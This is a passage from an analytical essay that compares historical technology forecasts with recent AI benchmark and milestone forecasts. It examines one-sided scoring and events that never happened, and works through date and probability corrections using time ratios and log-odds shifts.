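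She compared the success rates with those expected from random guessing. If an event were equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, a ten-year forecast, which has a seven-year window, would succeed 12% of the time (7 in 59), and a 36-year forecast would succeed 38% of the time. The average over all horizons is 21%. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

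On the direction of the errors, Mullins agrees with the earlier study: long-range forecasts were equally likely to be too early and too late. She tabulates signed errors by forecasting method, leaving out 12 extreme cases. For the five methods with more than a handful of forecasts, the results were:

| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Average signed error | Median signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
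| Expert opinion | 58 | 19 (33%) | −6.3 years | −6 years |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 64 (50%) | −0.8 years | 0 |
| Models | 107 | 63 (59%) | −1.4 years | 0 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 25 (69%) | −0.4 years | 0 |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 52 (67%) | +0.6 years | +1.75 years |

Across all methods, the 236 events that happened occurred about a year earlier than forecast, on average. The other 44% of the forecasts have no signed error because the researchers found no date on which the event occurred. If the forecast was for a technology that never appeared, it was an overprediction, but a failed forecast that a country's economy would grow by a certain percentage every year is harder to classify.

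The expert forecasts, nearly all from a 1964 RAND study, erred in both directions. Two-thirds of the events had not happened when Mullins's team checked, but those that had happened came an average of six years earlier than forecast. Anyone who looked only at the events that had happened would conclude that the experts had been too cautious.

Some events only appear to have come earlier than forecast, and we can't learn about the speed of progress from them. The RAND experts expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, though the bazooka had been in use since 1942. The experts may have had a different weapon in mind, and Mullins's researchers suspected that they themselves were misreading such forecasts. Mullins excluded 12 extreme errors. In nine of them the event came earlier than forecast, and in five of those nine the researchers had dated the event to before the forecast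 was made.

Mullins doesn't break the signed errors down by subject, so the row for qualitative trends comes closest to a figure for technology. All the forecasts in that row came from NASA's 1976 document on space technology. Their average error is close to zero, but individual errors ran from 21 years early to 22.5 years late. Eleven of the 36 events had not happened. NASA expected life-support systems that recycled everything for large crews by 2000, and engineers still didn't have them in 2017. It also expected high-frequency spacecraft antennas 180 metres across, but the actual figure in 2000 was 9.1 metres.

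The scoring method also produced some of the small errors. One NASA forecast was that between 1975 and 2000 the US space programme would collect more data in space than it had in 1974. The researchers used the middle of that range, 1987.5, as the forecast date and dated the event to 1988, so they recorded an error of half a year. The forecast was right, but its error was this small only because the midpoint happened to fall close to 1988.

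Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, was disappointed with it. In his 2019 review, he objects that the study treats every forecast as a claim that something will first happen in about a certain year, even when the forecaster meant something else. He also finds the comparison with random guesses unconvincing and advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

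Fye and colleagues provide the better evidence, because all the forecasts they studied were about technology. Mullins's similar finding adds only a little support, since the two studies share an author, a firm and most of their method. Still, anyone who claims that technology forecasts are generally too early has to explain why the researchers who compared predicted dates with actual ones found no such tendency among the events that occurred.

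### Computers against physical technologies

Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, report the highest success rate of any of these studies. They drew 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from forecasts made in the 1990s. Their sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on the future of warfare, the findings of an Army project, and a war novel by an Army intelligence officer. One of the statements was that armies would use robotic ground vehicles as scouts.

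Two years before the forecasts came due, ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four grading each one. The average grade was 0.76. If a grade of 0.5 or more counts as correct, 66 of the 81 statements were correct.

Kott and Perconti used a generous standard for availability. They counted a technology as available if any country had built a system that passed its tests, was selling it, or was using it even experimentally. They didn't require armies to have adopted it, because they wanted to judge technical progress separately from politics and war. But they treated hedged forecasts harshly. When a source had written that something might be possible if research went well, they turned it into a flat statement that it would be available by 2020.

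A few of the statements predicted slow progress. Two sources expected aircraft with lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles. A forecast of slow progress that turns out wrong is an underprediction. The average score combines both kinds of forecast, so it doesn't show whether they tended to overpredict or underpredict progress.

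The largest differences were between types of technology. The 38 statements about information technologies averaged 0.87 and the 43 about physical ones averaged 0.65, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Sensors scored 0.95, while weapons used against targets in direct view scored 0.50.

Albright had found the same pattern in Kahn and Wiener's list. He suggested this was because people in 1967 could already see computers becoming steadily more capable and cheaper, and only had to extend the trend. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers, robots and autonomous machines were more accurate than the rest, but their data didn't show why. The result for robots is surprising given the driverless-car forecasts that executives made by 2017.

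AI is an information technology, so this pattern weakens the case for correcting AI forecasts using the failure rate of the whole record. Most of the failures on Kahn and Wiener's list came from fields such as medicine, transport and defence. But the computer forecasts' high success rate doesn't prove that they were well timed, because a technology passes Albright's test whether it arrives 20 years before its deadline or one year before.

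None of these researchers counted technologies that appeared without being forecast. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study and of the field, since a country can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from one it wrongly expected. A complete record would count those surprises as underpredictions.

### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

Much of the reputation for overprediction comes from famous individuals. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. A common objection was that past thinkers had predicted the future badly. Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to check this, and he describes the check in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

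He wanted people who had thought about future technology but hadn't become famous for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, and counted only predictions from their nonfiction. Over about eight weeks, Arb searched 475 files, roughly a third of the three writers' published nonfiction. Its graders marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and rated how far it departed from conventional wisdom. The results below are for predictions at least 30 years ahead, and the percentages exclude ambiguous ones.

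| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | All predictions | Technical capabilities only | Difficult predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 6% |

If the ambiguous predictions count as failures, the overall figures fall to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. The results are a poor guide to timing because most of the predictions had no clear date, and Arb usually gave those the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

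Karnofsky found Asimov's forecasting record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's really bad. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and look at photographs on their telephone screens. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, and Heinlein thought medicine would conquer cancer and the common cold.

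These misses are overpredictions, but some of the successes came from predicting less progress. Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Karnofsky noticed that many of Clarke's correct predictions amounted to saying that progress would be unexciting. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were very safe, such as that there would be no time travel.

A much harsher review of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon at 10%. Several others on the list had made predictions too vague or too distant to grade.

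Part of the gap between these scores and Arb's comes from whose forecasts were scored. Kurzweil based his on the idea that technological progress accelerates in almost every field, so an error in that idea could affect all of them. Asimov and Clarke didn't rely on a single theory in this way. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. The worldwide rise at the time was about 0.3 years annually, and much of it came from poorer countries catching up.

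How predictions are graded matters at least as much. An admirer of Kurzweil put his success rate at 86%, citing the same Wikipedia list of predictions that the harsh review scored at 7%. Karnofsky reports that other graders, looking at the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009, found about as many true or mostly true as false or mostly false. Of his 1999 predictions for 2019, they rated 52% plainly false, and the false and mostly false ones outnumbered the true and mostly true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil too aggressive overall, with some notable successes.

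A forecaster's success rate also depends on how bold the predictions are. The harsh review gave a perfect score to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's bold claims. Karnofsky therefore cares more about whether forecasters made hard predictions and got some right than about how many they got right. He sees a recurring success rate of 40 to 50% on interesting predictions, including Kahn and Wiener's, and thinks the forecasters' main fault was sounding so certain.

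This is a reasonable argument for listening to futurists, which is what Karnofsky needed for his case about AI, but the futurists still overpredicted. If fewer than half of a forecaster's predictions come true by the predicted year, the median arrival date is later than the forecast. Readers of Clarke or Kahn should therefore have expected later dates than the ones they gave.

### Did forecasters mostly overpredict?

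Kahn and Wiener's list and the records of Heinlein and Kurzweil support the claim. Clarke's and Asimov's records support it weakly, since both men were wrong only slightly more often than right. All of these forecasters made bold predictions about what would exist, and all had an audience to interest. The military forecasts that Kott and Perconti assessed are evidence against the claim, because about three-quarters came true on a fairly generous test. Fye and colleagues found that technologies arrived earlier than forecast as often as they arrived later, and so did Mullins.

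These findings are compatible. In Mullins's sample, nearly half the forecast events had not happened when the researchers checked, but those that had happened came slightly earlier than forecast on average. "Mostly overpredicted" is a fair description of forecasts about whether bold new technologies would appear by a given year, but a poor one of the timing of those that did appear.

Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy gives seven reasons to doubt that anyone can learn much from old long-range forecasts. The most basic is vague wording, which can make the same forecast look too early or too late depending on how it is read. In 1964 the RAND experts expected a central data store "with wide access" to come into use between 1971 and 1991. Networked computers provided this early in that period or before it if wide access means thousands of people, but long afterwards if it means billions.

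Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. One document predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources Mullins's team found disagreed substantially, and one counted people aged 15 and over. Her team left 43% of its usable forecasts unsettled because it lacked time or information. If failed forecasts are harder or easier to settle than successful ones, the results for the remaining 57% are biased.

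The third reason is that forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and the fourth is that researchers usually have nothing to compare the forecasts with. Both apply to Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. Nobody polled other experts in 1967 on the same 100 innovations, so 45 successes could be a good result or a bad one. A forecaster can also reach any success rate by choosing easy enough questions.

Muehlhauser's fifth reason is that the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range forecasts ever went back to check them. His sixth is that the studies weren't experiments, so they can't show why some forecasts did better than others. Computer forecasts may have succeeded because computing is predictable, or because the people who wrote about computers made safer claims.

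The last reason is that old forecasts may differ too much from new ones. Today's forecasters often attach probabilities to precisely worded questions, and some have practised judging how confident to be. Karnofsky thinks such work deserves more trust than the casual remarks of novelists. Muehlhauser is less sure what to conclude, because he found no large study of varied forecasts looking ten or more years ahead that avoided all these problems. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would keep making long-range forecasts about its grants, with stated probabilities, so that it could eventually check its own record.

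## Do the two records measure the same kind of error?

The two records measure only partly the same kind of error. Researchers scored many old technology forecasts in ways that could reveal when a predicted technology failed to appear, but not when an unpredicted one appeared. Many AI forecasts have the opposite problem, because so far only progress that came sooner than predicted could have proved them wrong. Some of the difference between the two records therefore comes from how people collect and score forecasts.

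### Lists that can fail in only one direction

Kahn and Wiener's list could produce overpredictions and successes, but no underpredictions. The judges in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* could count a forecast as correct if the technology arrived by 2000, however early it came.

Technologies that nobody listed don't affect the score either, as Kott and Perconti concede in their own study. To account for them, a researcher would have to list the important technologies of 2000 and check how many of them forecasters had described in 1967. Until someone does this, nobody can tell how far the unlisted technologies would offset the failures.

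A forecaster can avoid the problem by also predicting that some things will not happen. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise on mental health care in which forecasters predicted that nine developments would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, five of the 18 predictions had turned out wrong. Errors in the first nine would be overpredictions and errors in the second nine would be underpredictions, but Kott and Perconti give only the total, so the result doesn't show which kind was more common.

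The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgement could detect errors in both directions. According to Open Philanthropy, one of his questions was whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. These answers cover every possible outcome, so a forecast that is too low is as easy to detect as one that is too high.

One-sided scoring also occurs in AI. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the next twelve months and then grades them. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. Its *Predictions* page records that the forecast missed the one-year deadline but later came true. The page defends the strict deadline, which is fair for grading forecasters. But for correcting a new forecast, it matters whether the event came a little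 late or never happened.

### Events that never happened

Signed errors can leave out most of a record's failures, because they exist only for events that have happened. Suppose a forecaster expects ten events, all in year 10. Four of them happen, in years 6, 8, 12 and 14, and the other six never do. The four signed errors are −4, −2, +2 and +4 years, which average zero even though eight of the ten events had not happened by year 10.

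Mullins, like Fye and colleagues, allowed a timing error of 30% of the forecast horizon. For a ten-year forecast, the event must therefore happen between years 7 and 13, and only two of the ten events fall in that range.

The average also depends on when someone grades the forecasts:

| Graded at the end of | Events that have happened | Average signed error | Underpredictions so far | Overpredictions so far |
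|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | 2 | −3 years | 2 | 0 |
| Year 10 | 2 | −3 years | 2 | 8 |
| Year 12 | 3 | −1.3 years | 2 | 8 |
| Year 14 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The forecaster overpredicted four times as often as they underpredicted, but the average signed error suggests underprediction until year 14 and no bias after that.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They keep those patients in the data and record that each one survived at least until the trial ended. Treating the six missing events the same way gives a median wait of more than 14 years and a time ratio above 1.4.

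Mullins counted events that had not happened as failures when she calculated success rates, but left them out of her signed errors. Of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis, 152 succeeded, 84 were about events that happened outside the allowed window, and 187 were about events that had not happened. Her finding that early and late errors balance comes only from the 236 events that happened. Even if all 84 mistimed events came early, the events that had not happened would outnumber them by more than two to one.

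Most of Mullins's forecasts weren't about technology, and some of those 187 failures may have been forecasts that nothing would change, such as one that most of the world's people would still live in Asia in 2000. When a forecast of this kind failed, she and her team didn't look for a date, so it has no signed error, and it isn't an overprediction of progress either.

Mullins's data also allowed larger errors for early events than for late ones. She finished her study in 2018, so an event forecast for 2000 could be at most 18 years late. If the forecast dated from 1964, the event could come 36 years early. She removed 12 extreme errors, all of more than 23 years, and they fit this pattern. Nine were for early events, seven of which had been forecast for 2000. The other three were for late events forecast for years between 1984 and 1990. No event forecast for 2000 could have been more than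 23 years late by the time she finished.

Mullins reused statistical tests from the project behind the study by Fye and colleagues, so their balance of early and late errors probably has the same limit.

### Dates that have not come yet

Many AI forecasts are now at the same stage as the ten-event example in year 8. In 2022, superforecasters predicted that AI would reach gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035. AI systems reached it in 2025, which proved the forecast wrong. If they had failed, the forecast would still be open, and nobody could call it an overprediction until 2035 had passed.

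The Forecasting Research Institute counts the Olympiad question among the 38 tournament questions with known answers because AI won gold earlier than forecast. Questions about AI milestones that are on or behind schedule remain among the 134 without answers. Anyone who looks only at the answered date questions will therefore overestimate how much forecasters underpredicted AI progress.

Mullins's team avoided this by leaving out forecasts whose allowed window had not yet closed. The superforecasters' Olympiad forecast was for 2035, with a horizon of 13 years, so its window extends about four years either side and the team would not have included it until about 2039. They would not have included the domain experts' forecast of 2030 until 2032.

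A similar rule changes the result of the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Two of the six milestones that Scott Alexander counted as early in 2023, writing simple Python code and transcribing varied accents, had forecast dates of 2026, so neither could have been late yet. Without them, at most four milestones were early and six were late or overdue, so forecasts that had looked balanced now show slight overprediction. With so few milestones, the difference could easily be chance.

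Early arrivals still count as evidence if forecasters gave probabilities. A grader can then compare how many events the forecasters expected by now with how many happened. Suppose forecasters answer 40 questions about distant milestones and give each a 5% chance of being reached within three years. They should expect two early arrivals. Someone who reported only those two would make good forecasts look much too slow.

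The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result very low odds, so it surprised them. How much we should learn from it depends on how many other milestones they gave similar odds, and how many of those have not happened.

### Scores on a fixed date

Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid this problem, because we learn the answer at the same time whether the forecast was too high or too low. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, the superforecasters predicted a MATH score of 13%, and the actual score was 50%. If the score had been 8%, we would have learned that their forecast was too high on the same day that we in fact learned it was too low.

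Forecasts can still miss by more in one direction than the other. The best score so far can't fall, and models had already reached about 7% on MATH, so the forecast of 13% could be at most about 6 points too high but up to 87 points too low. Averaging the errors in points would exaggerate underprediction. It is safer to count the errors in each direction or, as Prieto did, to find the percentile of each forecast at which the result fell.

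Before its due date, a forecast of a score can be proved too low but not too high, so until then it has the same fault as a forecast of a date. GPT-5.2, for example, beat the expert panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro about a year before the forecast came due.

The AI results from fixed-date questions that have come due deserve the most weight. These include both rounds of Steinhardt's forecasts, the benchmark questions on Metaculus, the benchmark scores from the 2022 tournament, and the survey at the end of 2024. Most of the benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were clearly too low, while those from the end of 2024 were wrong in both directions, some too high and some too low. The Olympiad date and the five milestones that ChatGPT met deserve less weight, although they are among the most striking misses.

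### Horizon, milestone, forecaster and probability

Even perfect scoring would not make the two records fully comparable, because they contain different kinds of forecast.

| | Deep-learning record | General technology record |
|---|---|---|
| Usual horizon | One to four years for benchmark scores, often longer for survey dates | Ten to 33 years in the best-known studies |
| Usual milestone | A score on a test | A technology that exists or is in use |
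| Usual forecasters | Superforecasters, AI researchers, users of forecasting websites | Strategists, government agencies, think tanks, writers |
| Probabilities | Often stated | Rarely stated |

The general record includes short forecasts. Kott and Perconti write that most technology forecasts made for business cover the next one to five years. Fye and colleagues scored forecasts with horizons of up to ten years, but their success rate doesn't show whether the failed forecasts were too early or too late. The 30% rule also allows less error at short horizons, about seven months for a forecast made two years ahead compared with nine years for one made 30 years ahead.

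Milestones differ in how much has to happen before a forecast comes true. A capability milestone is a result that a system achieves on a test or task, while a deployment milestone is a level of real-world use or economic effect. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because engineers had built some, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. The same technology can therefore give a forecaster a success or an overprediction, depending on whether the forecast was about its existence or its widespread use.

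Kott and Perconti tried an even easier test than availability. They asked whether each of their 81 military forecasts had pointed to a line of research that had made significant progress and was still active. At least 72 (89%) had. The average grade for availability was 0.76. Neither figure measures how many armies were using the technologies.

Most of the scored AI forecasts are about capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. These measures are closer to deployment, but the outcomes are not due until 2030.

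The forecasters also differ. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions. Open Philanthropy reports that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament where Tetlock's team first identified them, were for one to six months ahead. By contrast, Luu's *futurist predictions* gives Michio Kaku a score of 3% and says he relied on exponential progress in computers and biotechnology as a cure for everything.

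Even among institutions, the source of a forecast can matter more than its horizon. In Mullins's data, success rates barely changed with the horizon, but 68% of the forecasts in NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded, compared with 16% in the 1964 RAND study. The two documents covered different subjects and used different methods, so the gap doesn't show that NASA's forecasters were more skilled.

Old forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so researchers had to interpret their wording. Mullins took "likely" and "probably" to mean more than 60%, and scored forecasts that used these words as if they had said the event would happen. She left out forecasts that something "may" or "could" happen. A forecaster who used "likely" to mean 65% should be wrong about 35% of the time, but this rule counts each of those cases as a failure.

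Respondents to the AI surveys usually give the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, so about half the milestones should come late even if the forecasts are good. A similar failure rate is a worse result for Kahn and Wiener, who called every innovation they forecast "very likely".

### How much of the contrast remains?

The 2022 tournament comes closest to a fair comparison, because the same superforecasters underpredicted AI scores and overpredicted climate technology, both on short-term questions. Differences in forecasters or time horizons can't explain these opposite errors.

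The type of milestone might still explain the difference between the two records. The AI questions were about test scores, while the climate questions were about the cost of a fuel and the amount of carbon dioxide captured by working plants. Companies have to raise money and build things before the climate figures change. AI forecasts about use and revenue would be more comparable to the climate forecasts, but there are few of them and they erred in both directions. Driverless cars arrived later than forecast, while AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecast.

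One-sided scoring also doesn't fully explain the overprediction in the older record. When experts are scored on a list of predicted events, every error is an overprediction, but the list doesn't determine how many errors there are. When Mullins and her team checked the RAND experts' forecasts more than 50 years later, most of the events still had not happened. Counting the technologies those experts failed to foresee would add underpredictions to the record without removing any of the overpredictions.

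The two records therefore support narrower claims than people tend to assume. In 2021 and 2022, most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests a few years later. Over longer periods, forecasters expected too many bold technologies, especially physical ones, to exist or be in use by a given year. Forecasts about the same AI system could make both errors, because the system might pass a test years earlier than expected and still take longer than expected to change how people work.

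## How does the choice of record reverse the correction?

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 50% chance of arriving within eight years. A correction based on one AI forecast from 2022 would shorten the eight years to three. People usually draw the opposite correction from the general technology record, which could lengthen the eight years to twelve.

### Correcting a date

A forecaster can correct a date by multiplying the forecast wait by a time ratio from past forecasts, which is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait. In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts' median date for AI winning Olympiad gold was 2030, eight years away. AI won it in 2025, after three years, so the ratio is 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375. Multiplying the new forecast of eight years by 0.375 gives three years.

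The general record has no comparable ratio, because so many of its events never happened and have no wait to measure. The ratio of 1.5 used here is only an illustration. It means events take 50% longer than forecasters expect, so a forecast of eight years becomes twelve.

One event doesn't establish a ratio of 0.375 either. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If one more of the six had been as hard as the sixth, the models would have missed gold, and their next chance would have been in 2026. The ratio would then have been at least 0.5, and the corrected wait at least four years.

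The correction also depends on whose forecast is used. The superforecasters' median was 2035, which gives a ratio of 0.23 and shortens eight years to less than two.

Subtracting the experts' signed error of five years would also turn eight years into three, but only because both forecasts looked eight years ahead. For a milestone forecast to be two years away, subtracting five years gives a date in the past, while multiplying by the ratio gives nine months.

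The ratio has a much larger effect at longer horizons. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timelines with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that nine domain experts gave a median of 2046 for a much more capable AI system, whose requirements included passing for human in a two-hour conversation with someone trying to expose it as a machine. That date was 24 years away. Multiplying the wait by 0.375 gives nine years (2031), and multiplying it by 1.5 gives 36 years (2058).

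Using one ratio at every horizon assumes that errors grow in proportion to the wait. If they did, success rates under the 30% rule would be the same at every horizon. They were roughly the same in Mullins's study, but not in the one by Fye and colleagues.

### Correcting a probability

Other forecasts give the probability of an event by a fixed date. Adding or subtracting percentage points can produce impossible results, such as a probability below zero, so statisticians usually work with odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 90% is 9 to 1 and 50% is 1 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

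log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero. Higher probabilities have positive log-odds and lower ones negative.

Kahn and Wiener were about 90% sure of each innovation on their list, on the reading that Muehlhauser (2017) favours, and about 45% of them arrived. The log-odds of 90% are 2.2 and those of 45% are −0.2, so the correction is a shift of −2.4, which divides the odds by 11. A forecast of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, becomes odds of 1 to 11, or about 8%.

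The result depends heavily on what Kahn and Wiener meant by "very likely":

| Probability they had in mind | Shift in log-odds | A forecast of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −3.1 | 4% |
| 90% | −2.4 | 8% |
| 65% | −0.8 | 31% |
| 50% | −0.2 | 45% |

The same calculation doesn't work for the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. All four capability outcomes happened, and a success rate of 100% has infinite odds, so the correction would raise every forecast to 100%. The shift has to be assumed instead. A shift of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a 50% forecast to 73%.

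The survey from the end of 2024 gives slight support for a shift in this direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings. A shift of +1 would have raised the forecasts to 80%, 54% and 83%. But these are three related decisions by one company, and forecasts of 60% and 65% for things that happened are hardly mistakes.

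Shifting every forecast by the same amount is also an assumption. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) uses a more general formula:

corrected log-odds = *γ* × original log-odds + ln *δ*

Here ln *δ* is the shift, and *γ* stretches or squeezes the differences between forecasts. The −2.4 correction sets *γ* to 1. But a *γ* of 0.5 with a shift of −1.3 also turns 90% into 45%, and it turns 50% into 21% rather than 8%. With a *γ* of zero and a shift of −0.2, every forecast becomes 45%. We can't tell from Kahn and Wiener's list which of these is right, because it gives only one success rate for one level of confidence. Grading their second list, the 25 innovations they put at roughly even odds, would help. Programs such as *BRcal* (2024) can estimate *δ* and *γ*, but they need past forecasts made at several different probabilities.

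Analysts of American elections often use a plain shift of this kind. They take each person's predicted probability of voting and shift all the predictions until the expected number of voters matches a known total. Rosenman and Olivella (2021), in *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates*, show that this closely approximates a full calculation of each person's probability given the total. The approximation works best when the total covers many people whose true probabilities are close to 50%.

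In an election, though, the total describes the same people as the predictions, whereas Kahn and Wiener's 45% describes innovations they chose in 1967. Anyone who applies their shift to an AI forecast also assumes that today's forecaster is equally overconfident.

### Comparing the corrections

A time ratio and a log-odds shift can be compared once the forecaster says how uncertain the date is. Suppose the forecaster gives the milestone a 20% chance of arriving within four years, 50% within eight and 80% within sixteen. The odds quadruple each time the wait doubles, so the odds of arrival within *t* years are (*t* ÷ 8)². The corrections then have these effects:

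| Correction | Median wait | Chance of arrival within eight years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 50% |
| Time ratio of 0.375 (Olympiad) | 3 years | 88% |
| Log-odds shift of +1 (assumed) | 4.9 years | 73% |
| Time ratio of 1.5 (assumed) | 12 years | 31% |
| Log-odds shift of −2.4 (Kahn and Wiener) | 27 years | 8% |

The Kahn and Wiener shift is a much larger correction than the ratio of 1.5, even though both represent the general record. The same shift would change the median less for a forecaster with a narrower range of dates. With odds of (*t* ÷ 8)⁴, for example, the shift of −2.4 would give a median of about 15 years.

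### When early and late errors balance

Both corrections assume that past errors were mostly in one direction. If early and late errors were equally common across all forecasts, as both Fye et al. and Mullins found among events that happened, half of the time ratios would be below 1 and half above. The median ratio would be 1, so the forecast would stay at eight years.

The record could still show that the forecaster is too sure of the date. Under the 30% rule, a forecast of eight years succeeds if the event happens between 5.6 and 10.4 years after the forecast. In the study by Fye and colleagues, about 38% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded. A forecaster who gives that window a 70% chance should widen the range of dates until the window's probability is closer to 38%. The forecaster in the table already gives it only about 30%, so that forecast doesn't need to change.

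Sometimes a range needs to widen more on one side. The Metaculus forecasts that Prieto examined had no overall bias, but more than half of the outcomes below the median were also below the 10th percentile. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only about a fifth would have fallen that low. The forecasters could have kept their medians and extended the low end of their ranges to allow for much slower progress.

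### The break-even weight

A forecaster who thinks both records are relevant can give each a weight. With time ratios it makes sense to average the logarithms, so that an event that took half as long as forecast cancels one that took twice as long. If the deep-learning record gets weight *w* and the general record gets the rest, the combined ratio is:

ln(combined ratio) = *w* × ln(0.375) + (1 − *w*) × ln(1.5)

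The forecast stays at eight years when the combined ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Solving for *w* gives:

*w* = ln(1.5) ÷ (ln(1.5) − ln(0.375)) = 0.405 ÷ 1.386 ≈ 0.29

With these ratios, the forecast moves later if the deep-learning record gets less than about 29% of the weight and earlier if it gets more. Equal weights give a combined ratio of 0.75, or six years. The break-even weight is well below half because 0.375 is a larger correction than 1.5. Averaging the ratios instead of their logarithms would raise the break-even weight to 44%.

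Other ratios give very different break-even weights for the deep-learning record:

| Deep-learning ratio | General ratio of 1.2 | General ratio of 1.5 | General ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 16% | 29% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 37% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 65% | 76% |

The amount of data in each record and the spread of its errors can help set the weight.

The log-odds shift is +1 for the deep-learning record and −2.4 for the general record. The two shifts cancel when the deep-learning record gets about 71% of the weight. At equal weights, the average shift is −0.7, which lowers a 50% chance to 33%.

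A forecaster who gave the records equal weight and used both methods would therefore contradict themselves. The median wait would fall to six years, which implies a chance above 50% of arrival within eight years, but the forecaster would put that chance at only 33%. The contradiction comes from the corrections chosen to represent each record. The forecaster can avoid it by correcting the whole range of dates with one method and calculating the probability from the result.

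### Forecasters who have already adjusted

The time ratios and log-odds shifts come from forecasts people made before they knew about their errors. Someone who has since learnt of those errors may already have adjusted their forecasts. Applying the full correction to those adjusted forecasts would count the same evidence twice.

Suppose the forecaster first thought the milestone was twelve years away, then read about the misses of 2021 and 2022 and cut the forecast to eight. If 0.375 is the right ratio, it belongs with the original twelve years and gives 4.5 years. Applying it to the revised forecast gives three, which is too soon. The correction still needed is:

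remaining ratio = ratio from the record ÷ (revised wait ÷ original wait)

Here that is 0.375 ÷ (8 ÷ 12), or about 0.56. A forecaster who had started at about 21 years would need no further correction, and one who had started higher would have moved too far. The same applies to probabilities. If the forecaster has already gone from 40% to 50%, a total shift of +1 should take the forecast to 64%, not 73%.

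The original forecast is often unknown, because people seldom write down what they would have said without the lessons of past misses and may not be able to work it out afterwards. They may also have adjusted in both directions. Hadshar found that one team's summary in the 2022 tournament cited machine learning's record of reaching milestones sooner than expected. Another team's summary reported that Metaculus's date for artificial general intelligence had moved 15 years closer in recent months, but also mentioned about 75 years of optimistic AI predictions that had failed to allow for difficulties.

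The tournament's participants knew about past misses but underpredicted benchmark scores again. Forecasters who mention the correction may not have made all of it.

By the end of 2024, the situation was different, at least for respondents to the AI Digest's survey. In 2021, superforecasters had predicted 13% on MATH and the result was 50%, a miss of +1.9 in log-odds. To test what a second correction would have done to the survey's median benchmark forecasts, the table shifts them by that amount and, separately, by half of it.

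| Benchmark | Median forecast | With half the shift | With the full shift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 95% | 98% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 81% | 92% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 80% | 91% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 63% | 82% | 40.7% |

The full shift would have made three of the four forecasts worse. On FrontierMath it would have doubled a forecast that was almost exactly right. Half the shift would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld and worsened the other two. Four benchmarks are too few to establish how much correction those forecasters still needed, but it was clearly less than the MATH result suggests.

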